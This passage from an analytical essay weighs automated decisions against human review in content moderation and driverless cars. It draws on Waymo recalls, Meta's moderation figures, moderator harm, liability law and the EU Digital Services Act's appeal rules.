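A wrongful ban is hard to place in such a table because wrongly failing to ban an account can also do grave harm. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a San Francisco father who had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account, which held his email, contacts and years of family photographs. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. A person at the company had looked at the flagged material, but this did not prevent the mistake.

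The company took several actions against the father, some easier to reverse than others. Blocking a picture from being shared is fast and reversible, so software can do it on moderate suspicion. Closing an account cuts someone off from work and friends, and a report to the police starts a process that the platform can't stop. Given the same evidence, a platform could automate the block but have a person decide whether to close the account or call the police. The digital rights group EFF endorses the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards under which companies should automate removals and suspensions only when they are highly confident that the process is accurate. That is sensible, but a single standard of confidence will be either too strict for hiding spam or too lax for a police report.

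Evidence of war crimes is often violent footage, which terrorism filters are designed to detect. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied on execution videos posted on social media. In 2020 Human Rights Watch found that 619 of the 5,396 online items cited in its own reports, or 11%, had disappeared. The people who posted the items may have removed some of them.

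According to EFF, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the Arabic content the software deleted was nonviolent, a precision of 23%, rather than that it deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic content. The figure is several years old, but EFF reports that researchers in the region still find moderation overzealous.

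A platform can keep such a deletion reversible for years by hiding the video from the public and storing a sealed copy for investigators. Storing the copies costs far less than paying people to watch them all, although privacy law may limit how long a company can keep them.

### When waiting is the error

The graver a possible mistake is, the more reason there is to have a person decide the case, provided the person can act before the harm occurs. This condition is met for the police report, because nothing gets worse while a reviewer thinks.

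On 15 March 2019, a gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast part of the attack in a 17-minute live stream on Facebook. By Facebook's account, fewer than 200 people watched it live, and the first user report came 29 minutes after the stream began. The video was viewed about 4,000 times before the company took it down. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload.

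A faster reviewer would have made little difference to the live stream, because nobody flagged it until it was over. Checking the copies by hand, at 30 seconds each, would have taken 12,500 hours, or a day's work for about 1,560 people. A workforce of 15,000 could have done that, but each copy would have kept spreading while it waited for review. A person only needed to judge the original, and software could then match the copies to it.

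While a post waits for review, a platform can decide whether to hide it by comparing expected losses per minute, using the same method as the escalation rule. Suppose a violation does h units of harm per minute while it is up, and hiding a permitted post does w. Hiding the post until it is reviewed is better when the probability of a violation is above w / (w + h). The length of the wait makes no difference, because it multiplies both losses equally. The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, and 1% if a violation does 99 times as much harm per minute as hiding a permitted post.

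At that threshold, up to 99 harmless streams could be hidden for every real attack, and a wedding or protest can't recover the live audience it loses. The formula treats w as small and steady, which is truer of a recorded clip than of a live event. It also assumes that a reviewer checks the hidden content afterwards. The principle still holds for severe, fast-moving content. Hiding such content before anyone has looked at it is full automation, and the reason for automating here is that the harm is so severe.

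Driving is the extreme case. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Few errors are more serious, and no remote reviewer could have braked in time.

### Why a car can't simply stop

A platform that is unsure about a post can hide it for an hour with little harm. A self-driving car can stop and wait for help, but a stationary car can cause harm too. On a freeway, a driver following at 65 miles an hour needs about 100 metres to stop behind it, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. In a city, a stopped car can get in an ambulance's way, as happened during the San Francisco blackout.

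Driving on can be worse than stopping. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. Its software then started to pull the car over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying still would have spared her much of the injury, although pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a collision.

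Waymo had a milder failure of this kind in 2026. A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The resulting recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for hand signals.

The software therefore has to judge whether stopping is safe in each place, and that judgement can be wrong like any other. This limits how much escalation can achieve in driving. The rule for when to ask a person has to include the harm that asking can cause, and when a car stops in a live lane, that includes the risk to everybody behind it.

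### Thirty errors or three thousand

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. This was a *shared error*, a mistake that every copy of a system makes in the same situation.

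Suppose a fleet or platform makes 3,000 decisions a day, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 30 a day whether or not the decisions are connected. If they are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day strays from the average, is

√(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 5

so nearly every day brings between 20 and 40 errors. If all copies fail together, 99 days in 100 bring none and the remaining day brings 3,000. The standard deviation is then

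3,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 298

Real systems lie somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, the general formula for n decisions with error probability p is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 95 |
| 1 | 30 | 298 |

A correlation of 0.01 makes the spread more than five times as wide, even though it would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two cars.

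Errors that happen together do no more harm than errors spread over time if each does its damage separately. Repairing 3,000 scraped bumpers costs the same whether they all happen on one day or at 30 a day for a hundred days. Clustering matters when people have to respond to the errors. A platform that can settle 60 appeals a day can deal with 30 wrongful bans on the day they happen. If 3,000 appeals arrive at once, the last user waits 50 days and the average user 25, although the platform's error rate over the hundred days is the same.

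Shared errors also make a clean record less reassuring. The fleet whose cars all fail together would have to run for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of showing the fault even once. If the errors were independent, one day would be enough. This problem has little effect on Waymo's injury figures, since its crashes happened in many places and circumstances. The figures are weaker evidence about future software, or about an event the fleet has never been through, such as a major earthquake.

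People share errors too. Drivers skid on the same icy morning, and reviewers who apply a badly written rule all remove the same joke. In moderation, software can also repeat one mistake across many posts. Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and its systems then removed matching posts. The Oversight Board found in 2022 that 215 users had appealed and that 98% of them had won. Reviewers reversed those removals, but Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the case reached the board.

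### The school bus recall

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the new method interacted with an existing feature that kept cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. This error was more dangerous than the obstruction the feature was meant to prevent.

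The software release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it. All 3,067 driverless cars with the software had the fault.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that NHTSA, the federal regulator, began investigating Waymo in October because of a media report about one car passing a school bus. In its opening document, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Because the cars run identical software, a video of one car's error is evidence about the whole fleet, while a video of a human driver making the same error is hardly evidence about other drivers.

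The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during student pickup and drop-off, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it would. By early January the district's count had reached 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

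Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company began installing a correction on 5 November and had it in every affected car by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The cars already had the new software when the formal recall followed on 10 December, so Campus Safety's statement that the recall removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road is misleading.

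The violations continued, and NTSB lists incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The first followed a remote agent's wrong answer, which correcting the driving software alone could not have prevented. On 6 November NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the repair was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

The number of incidents after the repair doesn't show whether it failed, because that depends on the rate. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months. NHTSA's inquiry began almost a year after the repair, and by the spring of 2026 the fleet was driving about twice as many miles a week as in the previous October. Most of the incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if each car had become much less likely to pass a bus. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't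 calculate the rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March, and points out that an inquiry of this kind is not a finding. The later incidents do show that one update to every car did not end the problem.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's failures at freeway construction zones were clustered far more tightly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 times that cars drove into closed zones. In Phoenix, cars passed signs closing a ramp once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The other seven cases were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones.

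Thirteen entries in 38 days is about one every three days. If they had been unrelated, a day with five or more would occur roughly once a century, but this fleet had two such days in a month. Several cars running the same software encountered the same roadworks, and the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the cause of a fault that could let its cars drive into freeway construction zones. In June it recalled 3,871 cars, and all of them had new software by 29 June. NHTSA warned in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) that the fault raised the risk of a crash.

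Waymo cars again entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn, with at least eight doing so between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. California then barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States. The November recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

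Copies of an automated system share errors, but one correction can also reach all of them. Waymo took 12 days to change how 3,067 cars behave around school buses, while the five human drivers who passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January presumably kept their habits. A company can also restrict a whole fleet before it understands a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars slowed down for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop. Waymo responded by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by 20 April, before a full remedy existed. Similarly, a platform that finds a faulty filter can search for everything the filter removed and restore it in bulk.

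But a correction reaches every copy whether or not it works, and the freeway series suggests that at least two corrections didn't work well enough. An update can also introduce a fault, which is how the school bus problem began. Companies can limit the damage by releasing software in stages. If only 5% of a 3,000-car fleet has a new version, a fault in that version can affect at most 150 cars. Staging helps only if those cars meet the situation that triggers the fault and somebody notices, so a fault triggered by a rare situation can still reach the whole fleet.

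### What reviewing does to reviewers

Human review also harms some of the people who do it. In a survey of 213 content moderators that Ruth Spence and colleagues published in 2023, more than a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often reported more distress. A survey at one point in time can't prove that the work caused the distress, but the link with exposure makes it likely. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to court filings that became public in 2024. The moderators were suing over their working conditions, so their rate of illness doesn't apply to moderators in general.

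In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of 11,250 current and former moderators in the United States. That is about $4,600 each before legal fees. YouTube settled a similar case for $4.3 million two years later.

These sums are too small to affect what a company pays for review. A moderator who takes 30 seconds per post and works 230 eight-hour days a year decides about 220,000 posts, so $4,600 adds about two cents to the cost of each decision, compared with 17 cents in wages at $20 an hour. The real harm may be much larger. Suppose a quarter of moderators suffer an injury worth $50,000 for every year they work, and all of it comes from the 5% of posts that are gruesome. Each gruesome post then does about $1.13 of harm to its reviewer, more than six times the wage for reviewing it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a cost that is small on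 average can far exceed the wage for the worst material.

The psychological burden on moderators is a serious argument for automation. EFF wants software to assist moderators, not replace them, but accepts that it can relieve some of that burden. If software recognises a video of a beheading about as well as a person does, there is little reason to make anyone watch it.

Companies can make moderation less harmful without fully automating it. They can limit the time anyone spends on violent material, pay for proper counselling and let moderators refuse certain queues. Google researchers found in 2019 that reviewers' mood improved when they saw violent and extremist images in greyscale. These measures don't remove the exposure, but they are cheap, and some moderators have had to sue, which suggests that companies could do more.

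Partial automation also reduces exposure, since matching lets one person judge an image that thousands of others would otherwise see. But the remaining moderators can end up worse off if the company cuts staff in proportion to the number of posts they review. Suppose 100 people review 100,000 posts a day, of which 5,000 are disturbing, or 50 each. Software takes over 80% of all posts but only half of the disturbing ones, because those are harder to judge, and the company keeps 20 people. Total exposure halves to 2,500 disturbing posts, but each moderator now sees 125, two and a half times as many as before.

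Automated moderation also needs people to label the examples it is trained on. In 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, had read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to label training data for OpenAI. This labelling may expose fewer people to such material than permanent human review does, but it has to continue as new kinds of abuse appear.

The harm to reviewers is a good reason to automate decisions about gruesome material when software can make them accurately. It is a weak reason to automate decisions about satire, disputed news or quoted slurs, which are mostly harmless to read and which human judgement is most likely to help with.

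## Accountability and the right to contest a decision

Sparing people gruesome work is a strong reason to automate, but people often object that nobody would then be accountable for the software's mistakes. Accountability can mean explaining a decision, correcting it, paying for the harm or taking the blame. All four come after the decision, and most don't require a person to have approved it.

| | A wrongly closed account | A collision |
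|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Software can name the rule and the post, but a person has to settle what a disputed rule means | Engineers reconstruct the event from the car's records |
| Correcting | Software or a person can restore the account | Engineers can change the software, but nobody can undo an injury |
| Paying | The company, if the law gives the user a claim | The company or an insurer |
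| Taking the blame | People or organisations whose choices led to the mistake | People or organisations whose choices led to the crash |

Companies often explain their decisions badly even when they have the facts. European law requires platforms to give users reasons for a decision, but Tessa, Amram and colleagues report in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) that platforms often cite a breach of their terms without specifying which term. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, describes Meta closing the accounts of organisations and individuals without a clear reason. Moderation software could easily record the rule and the post it relied on for each decision.

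After a driverless Cruise car crashed in San Francisco in 2023, the company's report to federal regulators left out that the car had dragged a woman. Cruise later admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The car had recorded the event, so a driver at the wheel would have added little to the explanation. Smith wants Waymo to explain after each failure what happened, what it doesn't yet know, and when it has made the changes it promises. Outsiders can't easily check such explanations while companies refuse to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

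### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which means knowing how it will behave and being able to change that.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, and not only on what its makers wrote.
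3. So neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. So neither of them is responsible when it causes harm in such a case.
5. The machine can't be responsible either.
6. Therefore nobody is.

Matthias thought society would have to accept this gap or give up such machines, and considered the second option unrealistic.

The usual reply is that the law can make the operator liable. Employers already pay for their employees' negligence, and manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took care, whether or not they foresaw the particular accident. Waymo can't predict its next crash, but after 271 million miles it can estimate how many to expect and insure against them. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software, so an injured person has to show that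 the software was defective but not that anyone was careless.

This settles who pays but not who is to blame. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody who deserves it and an insurance payment doesn't satisfy them. The gap seems smaller than either philosopher suggests, though. Uber's managers chose to cut the crew of each test car from two to one, and Waymo knew its cars had trouble with school buses before the Austin incident in January 2026. We can judge people for choices like these even if they couldn't have predicted a particular crash. If everybody took reasonable care and a crash still happened, there may be nobody to blame, but that is also true when a tyre bursts because of a flaw no inspection could have found.

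The reply about liability is weaker for moderation than for driving. Few people would sue over a deleted post, and in the United States most such lawsuits fail because the law protects platforms' moderation decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users claim compensation, but only if the platform broke its obligations under the act, and an honest mistake may not count as a breach. Getting the decision corrected therefore matters much more to most users than compensation.

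### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

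Prosecutors charged the Tempe safety driver but not Uber, which partly fits this pattern. She was streaming a show, so some of the blame was fair, but she had no say in the braking delay or the size of the crew. The remote agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus is in a similar position, especially after headlines about "human error". Adding a reviewer so that someone is accountable can therefore make accountability worse. Green similarly argues that oversight rules shift blame onto front-line employees.

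Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what would count as real control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** For any outcome, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

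Neither condition requires a person in the loop. Software that blocks known images of child abuse could meet both. Uber's test car failed the first even with a driver in the seat, because it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It is also hard to name anyone at Uber who understood the risk of relying on one driver and accepted responsibility for it.

The conditions are better for diagnosing a failure than for approving a system, because they don't specify how well the software must respond to reasons. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming an executive who has no power to delay a release, which would only shift the blame from frontline workers to someone else with little control over the system.

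### Liability in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving from the person in the seat to a company. Under the act, a car is self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road so they can step in immediately. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than the one in Waymo's comparisons, which use the average driver.

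Each authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. If the car needs somebody on board who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge" and has immunity from prosecution for the car's driving while the self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light, regulators pursue the company and can fine it, order it to correct the fault or withdraw its authorisation. A robotaxi with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator.

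Under a 2018 law, if an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victims don't have to prove what was wrong with the software. The 2024 act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, and makes it a crime for companies to withhold or misstate important safety information.

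The user-in-charge is least protected when the car asks them to take over, because the immunity then lasts only for a transition period. Within that period, someone who was legitimately reading a moment earlier has to work out what is happening on the road. If the period is too short, the user again takes the blame for a failure they had little chance to prevent. The government's 2025 timetable was to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will treat such cases.

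### Verdicts and traffic tickets in America

The United States has no equivalent national law. States set the rules for drivers, and juries often decide who pays. In a Level 2 car, the person behind the wheel is still the driver, but a Florida jury decided in August 2025 that the manufacturer can share the fault.

The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The jury assigned him 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%.

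The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. The punitive damages show that a jury can blame an organisation as well as make it compensate victims. However, the verdict concerned a system that relied on a supervising driver, so it doesn't settle how a jury would divide fault when nobody is at the wheel.

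Traffic tickets raise a different problem, because police usually write them to a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. Texas already treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic law, so Austin could cite Waymo for passing school buses.

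A ticket might make a person drive more carefully, but it is a trivial cost to a fleet operator. Regulators have more effective penalties. California, for example, barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Regulators can also treat 20 violations as evidence of one fault, whereas a traffic court would handle them as 20 separate tickets.

### European limits on automated decisions

In moderation, the debate is mostly about the right to have a decision corrected. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, that this is a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The court also held that a credit score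 can count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A moderation decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 if a reviewer simply approves a classifier's score.

Vargas Penagos argues that moderation decisions fall under Article 22 because they affect the user's contract with the platform. Automated moderation can still be legal, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, and Vargas Penagos finds both in the DSA. On this reading, the law doesn't require a person when the platform first removes a post, but does involve one when the user complains. Requiring a person at the first removal would be a huge change, since the European Commission says automated systems make half of all moderation decisions without human control, according to heise online's *50 million times right*.

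In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the proposal, companies could justify a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the change before it can take effect.

An amendment to the AI Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the duty to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date matters much for moderation or driving, because the high-risk list doesn't include moderation and cars come under separate vehicle approval rules. Vargas Penagos notes, however, that the Commission could add moderation to the list.

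### Must a person hear every complaint?

Under Article 20 of the DSA, users have six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, about a moderation decision. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Lawyers disagree about whether this means a person must be involved in every complaint.

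In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't require a human to review every complaint. The law's introduction says that complaint-handling *systems* must be "subject to human review where automated means are used", which they take to mean the system as a whole. They would rather have a small group of well-paid experts check representative samples and improve the software than have thousands of hurried moderators glance at each complaint. But they think people who lose their accounts should generally be able to talk to a human.

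The EU's Copyright Directive gives this reading some support. It says that decisions to remove uploads "shall be subject to human review", so lawmakers were able to write a stricter rule when they wanted one.

EFF takes the opposite view on policy and wants human moderators to decide appeals. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question to the Commission by European Parliament member Pascal Arimont, treats Article 20(6) as a ban on letting software decide complaints alone. The wording favours this stricter reading, because the article is about how platforms take *decisions*, and an introductory passage can help interpret an article but can't override it. If people only audit samples, software still decides most complaints alone. The stricter reading leaves open how much work the person has to do.

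Griffin and Stallman also argue that reviewing every complaint would take an impractically large workforce, but this seems wrong given the figures in Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). In the first half of 2025, EU users made 2.25 million complaints about removed posts and 3.80 million about closed accounts. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take about 505,000 hours, or 550 full-time reviewers. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $10 million for the six months. This estimate leaves out managers and some smaller categories of complaint, and people would appeal more if appealing were easier, but Meta could easily afford the expense. The argument about hurried reviewers is stronger, although five minutes is ten times as long as the 30 seconds assumed for an ordinary post.

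It isn't clear how Meta decides complaints now. Its median time to decide a complaint was 0.9 hours for Facebook and Instagram together, compared with 9.2 hours for reports of illegal content on Facebook, which Meta says people always review. The difference suggests that software decides many complaints, though a better-staffed complaints queue could also explain it.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals didn't let users explain themselves or provide evidence. Meta denied breaking the law (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal will get a text box and can attach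 up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026).

Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to say who will review this evidence and how automation will be used. The Commission told the same outlet that closing this part of the case doesn't mean Meta complies with all the rules on reporting. No case about Meta's complaint handling is open, so the dispute over Article 20(6) may go unresolved for some time.

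### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users contest. Over two years, EU users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that, in the second half of 2025, very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube.

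Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the DSA data to a self-graded error rate. Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU show why it is a poor one. These are the results for the first half of 2025:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Complaints | Restored | Share of complaints that succeeded | Share of removals restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
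| Adult nudity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 377,837 | 55,618 | 25,689 | 46% | 6.8% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 105,829 | 27% | 1.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| All posts | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored 2.5% of its cybersecurity removals and the same share of its hateful conduct removals, but complaints about cybersecurity removals succeeded almost eight times as often. Few users contested a cybersecurity removal, and those who did nearly always succeeded. Users contested more than a fifth of the hateful conduct removals, mostly without success.

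A platform that makes more mistakes can have a lower reversal rate. Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly. The first removes 200 posts by mistake. Half of the users who wrote those posts appeal, along with 1% of the users whose posts broke the rules, so 100 of 198 appeals succeed, or 51%. The second removes 2,000 posts by mistake, and 10% of the users in each group appeal, so 200 of 1,000 appeals succeed, or 20%.

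The share of *removals* restored isn't an error rate either, because many wronged users never complain. Meta uses a version of it as a rough indicator of accuracy, but acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". It reports that it later reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram. For ordinary posts on Facebook, the figure ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English. Those differences could come from the software, users' willingness to complain or whoever decides the complaints.

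The last of these matters because the platform judges complaints about its own decisions. In the same six months, people whose reports Facebook had rejected made 1.94 million complaints, and Facebook then removed the post in 9.8% of cases. The campaign group HateAid tested several platforms by reporting content it considered illegal. Arimont cites HateAid's finding that 24% of its complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. More accurate initial decisions seem unlikely to explain the fall, since platforms removed only 57% of the reported content even after HateAid had tried every available remedy.

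### When outsiders decide

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the cases that reached a decision.

Most of those defeats were probably by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions by one of these bodies between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform hadn't sent the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user without seeing it. Platforms lost 88% of all cases if these are counted as defeats, and 59% of the cases where the centre could review the content. The centre disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a post up. Even these rates cover only decisions that users were persistent enough to appeal outside the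 platform, so they don't measure overall accuracy.

The system works worst for closed accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, because platforms nearly always failed to provide the content. It sided with the user in 35% of the disputes it reviewed. The centre takes 65 days on average, and its decisions aren't binding. Hughes (2026), who runs the centre, looks in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* at more than 1,000 disputes that three campaign organisations brought over posts left online. The centre found against the platforms in 68% of the posts it reviewed, but the offending content is still online in the vast majority of cases.

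Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about individual posts, but it chooses which cases to hear. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals, published 12 decisions and overturned Meta in nine of them. Because the Board selected only about one case in 100,000, this 75% reversal rate can't be generalized to the other appeals. The Board probably has more influence through its general recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board's first review of how Meta disables accounts led it to raise "due process concerns" (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*).

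### Can an appeal replace a review beforehand?

An appeal helps only if the user complains, the complaint succeeds and there is still some harm left to prevent. If a is the share of wronged users who appeal, s the share of their appeals that succeed, and f the share of the harm already done by then, appeals prevent

a × s × (1 − f)

of the total harm. Suppose half of the wronged users appeal and 80% of them win. If a tenth of the harm has already happened, appeals prevent 36% of it. If nine-tenths has happened, they prevent 4%. A reviewer who checked every removal beforehand and caught 60% of the mistakes would prevent 60%, assuming all the mistakes were equally harmful. With only half of the users appealing, no appeal system could match that, however good its decisions were.

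Appeals require much less human review than checking every decision in advance, though. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in six months, and users contested about one in 22 of those decisions. When a joke is hidden or a post is wrongly marked as spam, an appeal within an hour or two is a reasonable substitute for prior review.

An appeal after the decision is a poor substitute for a chance to respond beforehand when timing matters. The European Court of Human Rights has called news "a perishable commodity", and the EU's Media Freedom Act reflects this by normally requiring very large platforms to give a media outlet their reasons and 24 hours to respond before they suspend its account or restrict its content. Protesters and small campaign groups have no such right, although a suspension on the day of a march can do them as much damage.

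Appeals also give people little protection when the platform makes them hard to use. According to Maynard, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the second half of 2025. Many of those complaints may well have been abusive, but the risk of suspension could also deter users with a good case.

Closing an account is often serious enough to justify human review beforehand, and Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of how many reviewers that would take. About 103.5 million of Facebook's automated closures were for "account integrity", a category that includes fake accounts. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take about 9,400 people, so Facebook will have to rely mostly on appeals for them. Reviewing the other 1.9 million automated closures would take only about 170 people. Facebook could lock those accounts immediately and have someone decide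 within a day or two whether to close them.

An appeal cannot undo a collision, so any check that could protect a pedestrian has to happen before the car is on the road, when a company or regulator decides whether to let the whole system drive.

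## How good a system must be before human review is withdrawn

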